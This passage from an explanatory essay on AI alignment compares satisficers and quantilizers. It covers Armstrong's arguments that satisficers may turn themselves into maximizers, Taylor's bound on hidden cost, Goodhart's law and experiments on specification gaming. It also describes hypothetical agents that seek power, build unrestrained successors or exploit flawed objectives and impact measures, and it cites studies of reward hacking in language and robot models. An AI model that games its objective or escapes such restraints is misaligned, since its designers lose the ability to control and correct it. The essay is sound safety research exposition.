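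One reader suggested that an agent required to stay above the threshold in the future would avoid becoming a maximizer, since a maximizer might accept a 10 percent risk of ending up with nothing. Armstrong answered that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off once its expected utility was high enough, because its estimate could never fall if it received no more information.

Another reader hoped that an agent with hundreds of goals would be harder to satisfy by extreme means, because neglecting one thing that people value would probably damage others on the list. Armstrong replied that several thresholds reduce to one. If the agent needs E(U₁) > N₁ and E(U₂) > N₂, it can define U₃ as the smaller of U₁ − N₁ and U₂ − N₂ and require E(U₃) > 0. His version is stricter than the two separate thresholds. Suppose each difference is equally likely to be 2 or −1, and one is 2 whenever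 the other is −1. Both average 0.5, so the plan meets both original thresholds, but the smaller is always −1, so it fails the combined one. With either version, a long list helps only when the missing value depends on something on the list.

### Undefined behavior

Armstrong returned to the subject in 2015, and LessWrong's *Satisficer* page lists four of his posts from that March and April. In the first, on 5 March, he wrote that the real problem with satisficers is that their behavior is undefined, not that they "want" to become maximizers. The threshold doesn't limit a satisficer to the minimum required to reach its goal, though people imagine that it does.

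His example is an agent that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can reach it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could just press the button, but other plans also meet the threshold. It could turn itself into a maximizer of paperclips, or of almost anything else, as long as the button still gets pressed. It could also write an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction first, or send out another agent to turn the universe into cream cheese.

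The agent might bother with cream cheese even though it gains nothing by it, because a satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough as a whole. Simon's critics had likewise objected that his theory doesn't determine which good-enough option is chosen, though less was at stake.

Armstrong concluded that designers must build in any restraint they want. He tried to do so a few days later in *Creating a satisficer* (2015), with an agent that pursues a goal u and has to be acceptable to other agents that care mainly about a different goal, v. Jessica Taylor, who introduced quantilizers later that year, replied that the process creating this agent would still push towards the maximum of u while barely changing the expected value of v, and she questioned whether that would be safe.

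### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

Yudkowsky described the same weakness in terms of the successors an agent would approve. An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of building successors that decide as it does, and reflectively stable if it builds only such successors. On Arbital, he classes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 on expected utility would approve of building another satisficer that will meet the threshold, but it may equally approve of building a maximizer.

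This matters even if an agent doesn't completely rewrite itself. Even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a particular temperature, so programmers would have trouble deciding which constructions count as adding optimization. Inside the agent's own reasoning, a step that picks the highest-ranked option is often as simple to write as one that picks a high-ranked option at random. Yudkowsky thought a satisficer would reliably stay mild only if it ran entirely on fixed, known algorithms and built nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator.

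In April 2017, Armstrong went further in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, writing that satisficers are not even reflectively consistent, because they sometimes prefer to become maximizers. This happens in the game show, where Sally cannot approve of a successor that decides as she does, because it expects only 8.5 paperclips. Yudkowsky's description fits the many cases in which a satisficing successor would meet the threshold.

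The argument remains largely theoretical. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024), which credits the definition of reflective stability to Yudkowsky, reported that language models did not yet seem to be failing in this way. Those models had little opportunity to redesign themselves, so the finding is weak evidence about systems that could.

### Permitted or preferred?

The title of Armstrong's 2011 post claims more than his argument proves, and he gave a more exact account in *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017). Let g be a function that equals 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it. A satisficer wants g(E(U)) to be as high as possible. If policy p has a higher expected utility than policy q, a maximizer chooses p. The satisficer can choose p too, because

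E(U | p) > E(U | q) implies g(E(U | p)) ≥ g(E(U | q)).

With ≥ in place of >, a satisficer may always follow the maximizer's choice but does not have to. When both policies meet the threshold, it is indifferent between them. It may therefore become a maximizer, but it prefers to do so only if it would otherwise fall short of the threshold, as Sally would.

Permission can still be dangerous if many of the permitted options lead to a maximizer. In the example of the 100 plans, a satisficer with a threshold of 80 has 21 acceptable plans, and only plan 100 does harm. Suppose it can also build a maximizer in m different ways, each of which ends with plan 100. If it picks among all the acceptable options at random, the chance of harm is

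(1 + m) / (21 + m).

With no such routes, the chance is about 5 percent. With one it is 9 percent, and with 79 it is 80 percent. Nobody knows how many such routes a real system would have, or whether its search would treat the options equally, but Yudkowsky's point that an agent can add optimization in many places is a reason to expect more than one.

A satisficer may also seek power without becoming a maximizer. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once or stay alive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways. A maximizer stays alive in four of them, because staying alive leaves more endings open. A satisficer that picks at random among endings worth at least 5 always survives in two of the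 six and has an even chance of surviving in the other four. Their theorem extends the pattern to any decision procedure that designers can easily redirect by changing its goal. Turner's post *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* lists satisficers among the designs it covers, along with quantilizers that have a uniform base distribution over plans. The theorem counts possible goals, but designers don't choose goals at random, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular satisficer will seek power.

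A permissive rule can also let an agent become worse at its goal. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that may fall short of the best choice by up to ε, which amounts to a threshold on expected utility just below the maximum. Their agents discount the future, multiplying the value of each later step by another factor of γ. A change that does great damage much later can therefore look like a tiny loss today. Measured at step t, the worst possible loss is the smaller of

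ε / γ^(t−1) and 1 / (1 − γ),

where the second figure is everything the agent could still gain. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the agent could lose 0.07 out of a possible 10 at step 20, and all 10 by step 67. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would do so badly. But an agent that approves of a much worse successor is plainly not drawn towards maximizing.

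To rule out maximization, Armstrong considered an agent that must keep its expected utility between two bounds. If the bounds are 80 and 90, an agent choosing among the 100 plans cannot take plan 100 with certainty. But Armstrong saw that the agent could still mix an extreme policy with a deliberately inefficient one. If it takes plan 100 with probability 84/99 and plan 1 otherwise, its expected utility is 85, which is within the bounds, and its expected harm is about 848.

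## How does a quantilizer work, and what does it guarantee?

A satisficer's threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent will carry out, whereas Jessica Taylor's quantilizer gives every action a definite probability. There is a proven limit on the harm a quantilizer can do, even when nobody knows what the harm is. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page lists a post by Taylor on the idea from 28 September 2015, before MIRI announced her paper.

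### The algorithm

A quantilizer ranks actions by expected measured utility U and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution γ. Each action in that fraction has its probability under γ divided by q, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

The fraction will often end partway through an action, or partway through a group of actions with the same score. To deal with this, let H be the total probability under γ of all actions that score higher than action a. Let T be the total probability of all actions that score the same as a, including a itself. The quantilizer takes a with probability

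Q(a) = γ(a)/q, if H + T ≤ q;

Q(a) = 0, if H ≥ q;

Q(a) = (γ(a)/q) × (q − H)/T, otherwise.

The last line shares out whatever remains of the top fraction among the tied actions.

Suppose a delivery robot has to choose a route. Its measured utility rewards speed, γ records how often human couriers take each route, and q is 0.1.

| Route | Measured utility | Probability under γ | Probability for the quantilizer | Times likelier than under γ |
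|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through a private garden | 10 | 2% | 20% | 10 |
| Alley | 8 | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Canal path | 7 | 6% | 20% | 3.3 |
| Side street | 7 | 3% | 10% | 3.3 |
| Main road | 5 | 84% | 0% | 0 |

The garden and the alley take up 7 of the top 10 percentage points. The canal path and the side street are tied and share the remaining 3 points. They have 9 points between them, so each gets a third of the probability it would get if it fell wholly inside the top tenth. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, instead puts tied actions in an arbitrary order. If the side street came first, it would be chosen 30 percent of the time and the canal path would never be chosen.

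The robot never takes the main road, although couriers nearly always do. A quantilizer with a small q can therefore behave quite unlike a typical human. The guarantee is only that it is unlikely to do things that humans almost never do.

The agent doesn't need a complete list of actions. It can draw 1,000 actions from γ, rank them and pick one of the best 100 at random. If it already knows the score that marks the top tenth, it can draw actions one at a time and stop at the first that reaches that score, much as Simon's satisficer searches. Either method takes many draws when q is small. If q is one in a million, the agent needs about a million draws to find one action in the top fraction.

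### The bound on hidden cost

Taylor's guarantee depends on one property of the formula, which is that no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was under γ:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

For actions wholly inside the top fraction, the two sides are equal. For actions below it, the left side is zero. For actions on the boundary, H + T is greater than q, so (q − H)/T is less than 1 and Q(a) is less than γ(a)/q.

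Because no hidden cost is negative, replacing Q(a) with γ(a)/q can never lower the expected hidden cost:

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a).

The sum on the far right is the expected hidden cost of drawing from γ. The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. The agent doesn't need to know c. The proof doesn't use U either, so the bound holds however badly the designers chose their objective.

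In the 100-plan example, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 reaches the limit of 10 times the base harm because all the harm lies in the top tenth of the ranking. If plan 50 were the harmful one, the quantilizer would never take it and would do no harm. If every plan did 10 units of harm, the quantilizer and the base distribution would both do 10. The factor of 10 is the worst case, but it is likely when high scores come from exploiting a flaw in the objective.

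The bound is most useful when people would hardly ever take the harmful action. MIRI gives the example of an AI system meant to cure cancer that could lower cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common. If that strategy has a probability of one in a billion under γ, a 0.01-quantilizer would choose it with a probability of at most one in ten million, however high it ranked under U.

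### Why no other rule scores higher under the same bound

Many rules would keep an agent close to human behavior, but Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected measured utility of any rule that satisfies the 1/q bound for every possible non-negative hidden cost.

The proof first shows that every such rule must respect the same limit, P(b) ≤ γ(b)/q, on the probability P(b) of taking any action b. Suppose a rule exceeds this limit for some b, and a hidden cost of 1/γ(b) falls on b alone. The expected cost is 1 under γ but P(b)/γ(b) under the rule, which is more than 1/q, so the rule breaks the bound. If γ(b) is zero, any cost that falls on b alone has an expected value of zero under γ but a positive one under the rule, so the rule again breaks the bound.

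So each action can have probability at most γ(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the most measured utility within these limits by giving the highest-scoring action its maximum probability, then doing the same for the next highest, and continuing until the probabilities add up to 1.

For instance, a rule that always takes plan 99 would score 99 and do no harm in the running example, but only because the harmful plan is plan 100. The designers don't know that. If plan 99 were the harmful one, the rule would cause the full harm of 1,000, a hundred times the base harm.

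A closer competitor is best-of-n sampling, in which a system draws n options from γ and takes the one with the highest score. This rule also has a bound, since the system can take only an action it has drawn, so no action becomes more than n times as likely as it is under γ. Another competitor gives each plan a weight that grows by a fixed percentage with each point of measured utility. The table compares both with the quantilizer on the 100 plans. In the last row, the weights grow by about 22 percent per point, which gives the same mean score as the quantilizer.

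| Rule | Times likelier that the agent takes plan 100 | Mean measured utility | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 draws | 9.6 | 91.4 | 96 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 95.5 | 100 |
| Best of 19 draws | 17.4 | 95.5 | 174 |
| Exponential weights | 18.2 | 95.5 | 182 |

Best-of-10 has the same guarantee as the quantilizer but scores about 4 points lower. The other two rules match the quantilizer's score but cause over 70 percent more expected harm.

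Exponential weights matter because they are the ideal result of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. Developers reward a model for responses that people would rate highly and penalize it for drifting from an earlier version of itself. A commenter on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* cites this penalty as a reason not to credit quantilizers with the idea of staying close to a safe policy. The commenter thinks the important part of Taylor's work is the optimality theorem, which applies when designers can specify a policy they know to be safe but know almost nothing else about the true costs.

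Carey points out a more serious weakness in algorithms that add an imitation score to a performance score and pick the action with the highest total. If the agent chooses from a continuous range, such as the angle of a steering wheel, each exact action has probability zero under γ, so an algorithm that picks just one has no limit on its possible loss. A quantilizer keeps its guarantee because it spreads its choice over a range of actions.

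### Goodhart's law and the choice of q

In January 2016 Taylor gave a second justification for quantilizers, as a defense against Goodhart's law. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it for control. For example, short waiting times may be a sign of a good hospital until managers get bonuses for shortening them.

On this reading, U is an estimate of the true value of each action, and the designers know only that it is fairly accurate for ordinary actions. More exactly, they know that the average size of the error under γ is at most k. They don't know where the errors are, so they prepare for the worst arrangement. In the worst arrangement U never underrates an action, because an underrated action would be a pleasant surprise. The errors then behave like a hidden cost with an average of k, and a quantilizer's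 true expected value is at least

(mean measured utility) − k/q.

Taylor showed that no rule has a higher guaranteed value than the best quantilizer. If doing nothing is worth zero and the best quantilizer's guaranteed value is negative, the agent should do nothing.

The formula also shows how to choose q. For the 100 plans, the mean measured utility of a quantilizer is 100.5 − 50q and k is 10, so the guaranteed value is

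100.5 − 50q − 10/q.

As before, this is −4.5 for q = 0.1 and 40.5 for imitation (q = 1). The best value of q is about 0.45, where the agent draws from plans 56 to 100 and can expect at least 55.8. Quantilization therefore beats imitation in this example, but not at q = 0.1. If k were 0.5, the best q would be 0.1. If k were 50 or more, the agent could do no better than imitate. Designers therefore need some idea of k, which is awkward because k measures harm that they left out of their objective.

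Research on language models now relies on a similar assumption. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) concerns best-of-n sampling with a reward model, a program that predicts how good a response is. The reward model may be accurate only for typical responses. As n grows, the system chooses less typical responses, and their true quality can suffer. The paper's remedy differs from Taylor's in that it still picks the highest-scoring response, after subtracting a penalty from the scores of unusual ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of such methods, the true reward rises and then falls as selection becomes stricter. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the turning point.

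Softer selection had a limited effect in an experiment with robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The system drew 75 candidate actions and chose among them at random, favoring those with higher scores from a second model. Without this selection, the robots completed 43.8 percent of their tasks safely. The better settings added about 8 or 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain, and no setting was best on every measure for every type of error. The rule was not a quantilizer, so the result doesn't test Taylor's theorem, but it does show that being less strict about scores can reduce performance when the scores contain useful information.

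### When the assumptions hold

The guarantee assumes that the base distribution is safe. If people's ordinary actions already cause a lot of hidden harm, ten times that amount may be a disaster. Taylor and colleagues called the choice of distribution the main problem with quantilizers. The distribution has to be safe to draw from at random, and an action in its top 1 percent has to be likely to solve the task. These requirements conflict when the task is hard. If only one human attempt in a million would succeed, q has to be about one in a million, and the bound then allows up to a million times the base harm. LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

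The guarantee also covers only a single decision, though *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends it to sequences of decisions if the costs are independent.

Carey examined the remaining assumption, that hidden costs are never negative. He split the true value of an action into an explicit reward, U, and an implicit reward, I, which the agent can't see and may be good or bad. Like Taylor, he trusted human habits, assuming that the average implicit reward of human demonstrations is at least −k. The best strategy depends on how good or bad the implicit reward can be.

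When the implicit reward has an upper limit, the quantilizer has the best guarantee. If the limit is zero, Carey's case is the same as Taylor's. If actions can be better than they look by up to some amount b, the guaranteed value falls by a further b(1 − q)/q, which is about 6 points when q = 0.45 and b = 5. It falls because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the demonstrations, so an average loss of k may conceal greater harm.

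**The implicit reward has a lower limit but no upper limit.** Suppose no action can hide a loss greater than L. Then either maximizing or imitating has the best guarantee, and a quantilizer between them does worse. An action outside the top fraction, which the quantilizer never takes, might have an enormous hidden benefit. The demonstrations would then look good on average even if every action in the top fraction had the full hidden loss L. An agent that risks losing L either way gets a better guarantee by taking the action with the highest measured utility. In the example of the 100 plans with k = 10, maximizing guarantees 100 − L and imitating guarantees 40.5, so maximizing is better if L is below 59.5 and imitating is better if L is above it.

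When the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee. Suppose plan 1 has a hidden benefit of 1,000,000 and plan 100 has a hidden harm of the same size. An agent that copies the base distribution takes both plans equally often, so the benefit and harm cancel out on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 never takes plan 1 and takes plan 100 one time in ten, for an expected loss of 100,000.

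Taylor's reading of Goodhart's law avoids this last problem by making a stronger assumption, which limits the average size of the errors so that a large benefit cannot cancel a large harm. The average error in the example would be 20,000, and designers would know from the start that U was a poor guide. Carey's weaker assumption may be more realistic for an AI system that acts freely in the world, because ordinary actions can have enormous benefits or harms. In that case the quantilizer's guarantee no longer holds, and Taylor acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers perform badly when ordinary actions have very high or very low expected utility.

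### Experiments with quantilizers

Carey tested quantilization on three computer tasks in which he gave the agent a misleading objective:

- In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a finish line quickly, but the agent's objective rewarded it for being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, but the objective rewarded leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the objective was the game's own score, which a player can run up by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey subtracted points for that trick when he measured true performance.

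He collected recordings of people playing Mountain Car (901), Hopper (3,835) and Video Pinball (380). He ranked the recordings by the misleading objective and trained neural networks to copy the top fraction. For comparison, he trained one network to copy all the recordings and a reinforcement learning agent to maximize that objective.

The maximizers behaved as Carey had feared. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers beat the maximizers on true performance in all three tasks. Carey's abstract says that quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks, but his results against plain imitation were weaker. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, while those with a larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat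 worse than imitation.

The theory did not predict this pattern. Quantilization did best in Hopper, but only Video Pinball met the conditions for the guarantee, because the trick in that game could only lower true performance. In Hopper, the recordings with the most forward lean also happened to show better hopping. Carey also noted that his quantilizers were approximations, since they used a sample of human play rather than the full base distribution, and a network that copies the best recordings imperfectly may perform worse than the recordings.

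*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2017) had earlier studied a version that needs no human demonstrations. Its agent sometimes observes a false reward and can't tell when. The agent picks at random among ways of getting at least a set amount of observed reward, which is a threshold on outcomes. Suppose 21 situations show a reward of 0.8 or more, but one of them is really worth 0, and the agent can stay in whichever it picks. Its average true reward is then at least 0.8 × 20/21, or about 0.76. A maximizer might pick the one worth 0 and get nothing. The guarantee weakens if the agent has to spend much of its time traveling between rewarding situations, as it does in many environments.

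### Mild optimization and low impact

In their 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues presented quantilization as one approach to mild optimization, the wider goal of building a system that stops once it has done its task pretty well and makes plans that are clever enough for the task but not as clever as possible. They grouped mild optimization with other research on error tolerance, which aims to make a system safe even if its objective is wrong, rather than with research on specifying the right objective.

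Taylor and colleagues found partial precedents in existing software. Programmers often stop training a model early, because one that fits its training data too closely does worse on new data. Game designers limit how far ahead a computer opponent can search, because they want it to challenge the player without always winning, and that goal is hard to write down. Both methods are ad hoc. Taylor and colleagues suggested building versions of Atari games with glitches that a clever player could exploit, then looking for methods that score well without using the glitches. Carey's pinball experiment was a similar test.

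Yudkowsky considered quantilizing a possible step towards mild optimization, though not exactly what designers want. On Arbital he described it as maximizing against an adversary who can make unlikely outcomes arbitrarily bad. A quantilizer aims at a range of good outcomes because the adversary could ruin any single one. But some good outcomes are very unlikely if things go on as they are. Yudkowsky thought a quantilizer might deliberately fall short of these in the long run, because its rule limits improbable outcomes whether they are good or bad.

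Mild optimization also differs from low impact, another goal of error-tolerant design. Arbital's *Low impact* defines a low-impact agent as one intended to avoid disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects in general. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) wanted a definition under which even a powerful AI with a dangerous goal would not change the world extensively. As Taylor and colleagues summarize their approach, designers choose a few variables that describe the world, and the agent predicts their values under its plan and under a default policy, such as doing nothing. The difference between the two predictions counts as the agent's impact.

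A low-impact agent may still optimize as hard as it can for an objective that includes a penalty for impact. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that builds a house. The owner moving in would change the owner's life and the local economy, which would add to the measured impact. The system could therefore score better by building the house and keeping the owner out. A mild optimizer would search less hard for ways to reduce measured impact, so it would be less likely to find such a flaw in the measure.

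Suppose an agent chooses among the 100 plans by maximizing measured utility minus measured impact. If the impact measure registers the harm in plan 100, the agent takes plan 99 and does no harm. If the measure misses that harm, the agent takes plan 100 every time. A 0.1-quantilizer takes plan 100 one time in ten in either case.

Mildness alone isn't enough either. Yudkowsky pointed out that a system might find a plan that took little effort and still covered galaxies with pink cars. He wanted an agent to have a small, clearly achievable goal and a penalty for impact, and to optimize both mildly, so that safety would depend less on any one of these safeguards.

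## Which objections to satisficing did the 2015–2016 proposals engage?

MIRI presented quantilization as a formalization of satisficing, and the two procedures are identical for one way of searching. The objections that economists, philosophers and alignment researchers had raised against satisficers might therefore apply to quantilizers too. MIRI's 2015 announcement, the 2016 research agenda and Arbital's article on mild optimization address only some of those objections.

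### When a satisficer is a quantilizer

Suppose a satisficer draws options one at a time from the base distribution γ, each draw independent of the last. It stops at the first option whose expected utility reaches its threshold. Let G be the total probability under γ of all the options that reach it. The agent takes an acceptable option a if it draws a at once, or draws one unacceptable option and then a, or two unacceptable options and then a, and so on. The total probability is

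P(a) = γ(a) + (1 − G)γ(a) + (1 − G)²γ(a) + … = γ(a)/G.

This is the quantilizer's formula with q = G, so q is the share of the base distribution that meets the threshold. An agent that crosses off the options it rejects has the same selection probabilities, because crossing them off doesn't change the relative odds of the acceptable options.

In the example of the 100 plans, a satisficer with a threshold of 80 that searches in this way is a quantilizer with q = 0.21. Other thresholds correspond to other values of q:

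| Threshold | q | Average number of draws | Mean measured utility | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 75 | 20 |
| 80 | 0.21 | 4.8 | 90 | 48 |
| 91 | 0.10 | 10 | 95.5 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

The two agents behave differently when the options change, because the satisficer keeps the same threshold while the quantilizer keeps the same q. Suppose the market weakens and every plan scores 15 points less. Only plans 95 to 100 now reach 80, so the satisficer's q falls to 0.06 and its expected harm rises to 167. The quantilizer with q = 0.21 still draws from plans 80 to 100, so it gets a lower score but its expected harm stays at 48. If scores fell by 21 points or more, no plan would reach 80 and the satisficer would search forever.

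Simon's own agent lies between the two, since its aspiration level changes with experience. If an agent adjusts its level until it needs about five draws to find an acceptable option, its q will end up near 0.2 whether the market is strong or weak. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* has a threshold that its designers choose beforehand, but the paper lists as an open question how such an agent could adapt the threshold as it gains experience.

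A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, so the match is exact only if the satisficer's threshold also applies to expected utility. Simon applied his threshold to outcomes. A satisficer of his kind that draws from γ still takes each acceptable option with probability γ(a)/G, so its expected hidden cost is at most 1/G times that of γ, the same limit as a quantilizer's. But it rejects any plan that could have an unsatisfactory outcome, so the options it accepts may not be the ones with the highest expected utility, and it can achieve less measured utility than a quantilizer.

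The match fails more seriously when a directed search supplies the options. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) analyzes a common search method of this kind. The method samples solutions, scores them, shifts its distribution towards a fixed percentage with the highest scores, and repeats. An idealized version that keeps the top tenth each round would narrow the 100 plans to plans 91 to 100 after one round and to plan 100 after two. A satisficer with a threshold of 80 would accept the first plan this search offered, and after two rounds that would always be the harmful plan. Each round divides q by ten, although the satisficer's threshold stays the same.

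Goschin and colleagues also found that when scores are noisy, the method optimizes a quantile of the scores instead of expected utility. Suppose option A always scores 10, while option B scores 50 one time in ten and otherwise 0. A averages 10 and B only 5. But if half the draws are A and half are B, the top 5 percent of the scores all come from B, so the search moves towards the worse option. A quantilizer avoids this error only if it estimates each action's expected utility before ranking the actions.

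The equivalence supports MIRI's description, but it also shows that the description omits an important difference from Simon's theory, which has no base distribution. Without one, a satisficer has no fixed q and no limit on hidden cost.

### Limiting the average divergence

Another way to restrain an agent is to charge it for departing from its usual behavior. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun developed a theory of this kind in the early 2010s, under the name of information-theoretic bounded rationality. Their agent starts with a prior policy, which plays the part of γ, and pays for the information processing needed to change it. It chooses the probabilities P that maximize

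Σ P(a) × U(a) − λ × Σ P(a) × log(P(a)/γ(a)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P has moved from γ on average, and λ sets how heavily that change is penalized. The solution gives each action a weight of γ(a) × e^(U(a)/λ). With these exponential weights, a few actions can become far more likely than they were under γ, as long as the gain in expected utility outweighs the penalty on the average change.

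*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* puts this rule and the quantilizer in one family. The family replaces the second sum with the Rényi divergence,

D_α(P‖γ) = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ P(a) × (P(a)/γ(a))^(α−1),

where α controls how heavily the measure counts the largest changes. As α approaches 1, the divergence becomes the average that Ortega and Braun used. As α approaches infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio P(a)/γ(a), and the best response is a quantilizer. Values in between give a mixture of the two kinds of behavior.

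With the 100 plans and λ = 5, exponential weights lead to an expected harm of about 180. The rule that pays for the largest ratio chooses q to maximize

100.5 − 50q − 5 × log(1/q),

which gives q = 0.1 and an expected harm of 100. If λ falls to 0.5, the expected harm becomes 865 under exponential weights, and the other rule sets q to 0.01 and always takes plan 100. If λ stands for the cost of computing, then, both agents lose their mildness as computing gets cheaper, as a bounded-optimal agent does.

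Taylor's quantilizer stays mild because its designers fix q instead of penalizing small values of it. Suppose one action in a million scores 100 and all others score 0. At λ = 5, an agent that weights actions exponentially by score takes the rare action 99.8 percent of the time, and an agent penalized for the largest ratio of its action probabilities to the base probabilities takes it every time. A quantilizer with q fixed at 0.1 takes it at most once in 100,000 decisions on average, whatever its score.

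That strictness can make a quantilizer useless. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not the way a human does. It usually fails when it imitates a human, so a quantilizer based on the imitation will also usually fail unless q is very small. With a smaller α, the agent may solve the puzzle, but there is little assurance that it does so in a humanlike way.

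### Is a quantilizer a maximizer with short plans?

A LessWrong post dated 16 November 2021 argues that a quantilizer does about as well, on any goal, as a perfect optimizer that can only use short strategies. A strategy here is a string of bits, such as a program that carries out a plan. According to the post, choosing the best strategy of at most n bits is roughly equivalent to quantilizing with q = 2^(−n), which is about one in a thousand for n = 10 and one in a billion for n = 30.

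The argument also works in reverse. Suppose γ produces strategies by something like coin flips, so that it favors short ones. The best n-bit strategy then has probability at least about 2^(−n), so every strategy in the top 2^(−n) of the distribution does at least as well. A quantilizer with q = 2^(−n) therefore does at least as well as an optimizer restricted to n-bit strategies.

Conversely, a short program can generate a long numbered list of strategies that look like random draws from γ. About one in 2^n of them will be in the top 2^(−n), so the first such strategy should appear within a few times 2^n entries, and its number takes about n bits to write down. An optimizer with slightly more than n bits can therefore specify a strategy as good as those the quantilizer uses, and it may find a better one.

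The agents match only up to a constant c, which is the extra bits needed for things like the program that generates the list. If c is 50, q has to be about 10¹⁵ times smaller before the quantilizer is sure to match the optimizer. The argument therefore has little relevance to q = 0.1, and more to the tiny values of q that hard tasks might require.

The restricted optimizer is close to a bounded-optimal agent. Russell and Subramanian's imaginary chess computer had room for 67 million bits. If one ignores running time, the best program for it corresponds to a quantilizer with q of about 2^(−67 million), which is too small to restrain the optimization.

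The post concluded that quantilizers are a failure because MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and found that unsatisfactory. The conclusion doesn't follow for the quantilizers Taylor had in mind, whose base distribution comes from human behavior. Suppose a ten-bit command starts a dangerous plan that has the highest score but that people would choose only once in a billion times. An optimizer limited to ten bits always takes it, while a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 takes it at most about once in a million times. But for a hard task with an enormous number of possible strategies and a tiny q, the argument is a fair warning that random choice alone provides little safety.

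### The four older objections

The MIRI and Arbital texts of 2015 and 2016 do not mention the economists and philosophers who had argued over satisficing, but they do contain answers to some of its critics.

The 2015–2016 proposals come closest to the older debate when they address the objection that satisficing doesn't specify where to set the threshold or which of the acceptable options to choose. Taylor and colleagues grant that an agent that satisfices expected reward "would work fine" if it found easy strategies before extreme ones, but they repeat Bostrom's warning that it may find an extreme one first. Simon also didn't specify the order in which an agent searches its options.

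Quantilization addresses half of this complaint. Once the designers have supplied γ, U and q, the definition gives the exact probability of every action, so they don't need a theory of which good-enough action comes first. But Simon's critics had also asked what makes an option good enough, and designers face a similar question about what makes a choice of γ and q good enough. MIRI conceded that the method "depends strongly on how we specify the action distribution γ". Taylor and colleagues proposed extending the method to tasks where such a distribution is hard to specify, but did not say how.

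*Embedded Agency* (2019) takes up this weakness. It compares a quantilizer to someone picking at random from a heap of apples that contains one rotten apple, which is safe if the heap is large enough. It asks where trusted distributions come from, how designers can estimate the expected error and how they should choose the acceptable risk. It also warns that raising the acceptable risk seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

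With the 100 plans, the designers see the mean score rise from 75.5 to 95.5 to 100 as they lower q from 0.5 to 0.1 to 0.01. The expected harm, which they can't see, rises from 20 to 100 to 1,000. Someone who judged the system by its scores would keep lowering q. A satisficer's designers face a similar temptation to raise its threshold, so the new proposal is only a partial advance on this point.

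The 2015–2016 proposals answer the charge that it is irrational to knowingly choose the worse of two available options better than Slote did. Pettit argued that whatever makes one option better is also a reason to choose it. Taylor's abstract starts from cases where the utility function "does not quantify everything the operators care about". In such cases a higher score may come from a flaw in the objective, so designers have a reason to want an agent that sometimes chooses plan 91 over plan 100, even when comparing all the scores takes no time or effort.

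This answer works for the designers, but less well for the agent if the agent values only U. Plan 91 is worse by U, so Pettit could still call the choice irrational. One could reply that the agent should value what the designers value and treat U as an estimate, but then it would be choosing the policy with the best guaranteed result, not an option it considers worse. Either way, the texts give a reason for mildness but don't defend Slote's stronger claim that choosing a merely satisfactory option needs no such reason.

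Stigler objected that a satisficer who counts the cost of search is really a maximizer. This does not undermine quantilizers, because the proposals already treat a quantilizer as a maximizer with an extra cost included. Taylor and colleagues justify quantilizing as the optimal strategy when an unknown cost function is as inconvenient as possible without making the average action costly. They hope to "make mild optimization part of the AI system's goal" through assumptions of this kind.

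However, the quantilizer's extra cost differs from Stigler's search cost. If search were free, Stigler's buyer would always choose plan 100 from the 100 plans, but a 0.1-quantilizer would still choose it only one time in ten.

The proposals do not address the regress of deciding how much to think. Arbital recommends studying mild optimization mainly through "unbounded analysis", the analysis of idealized agents with unlimited computing power. Such agents never need to decide when to stop thinking. Yudkowsky did list being able to run on real, limited machines among the requirements of the Other-izer Problem, his name for the open problem of finding a workable alternative to maximizing. But he did not discuss how a limited machine would divide its time.

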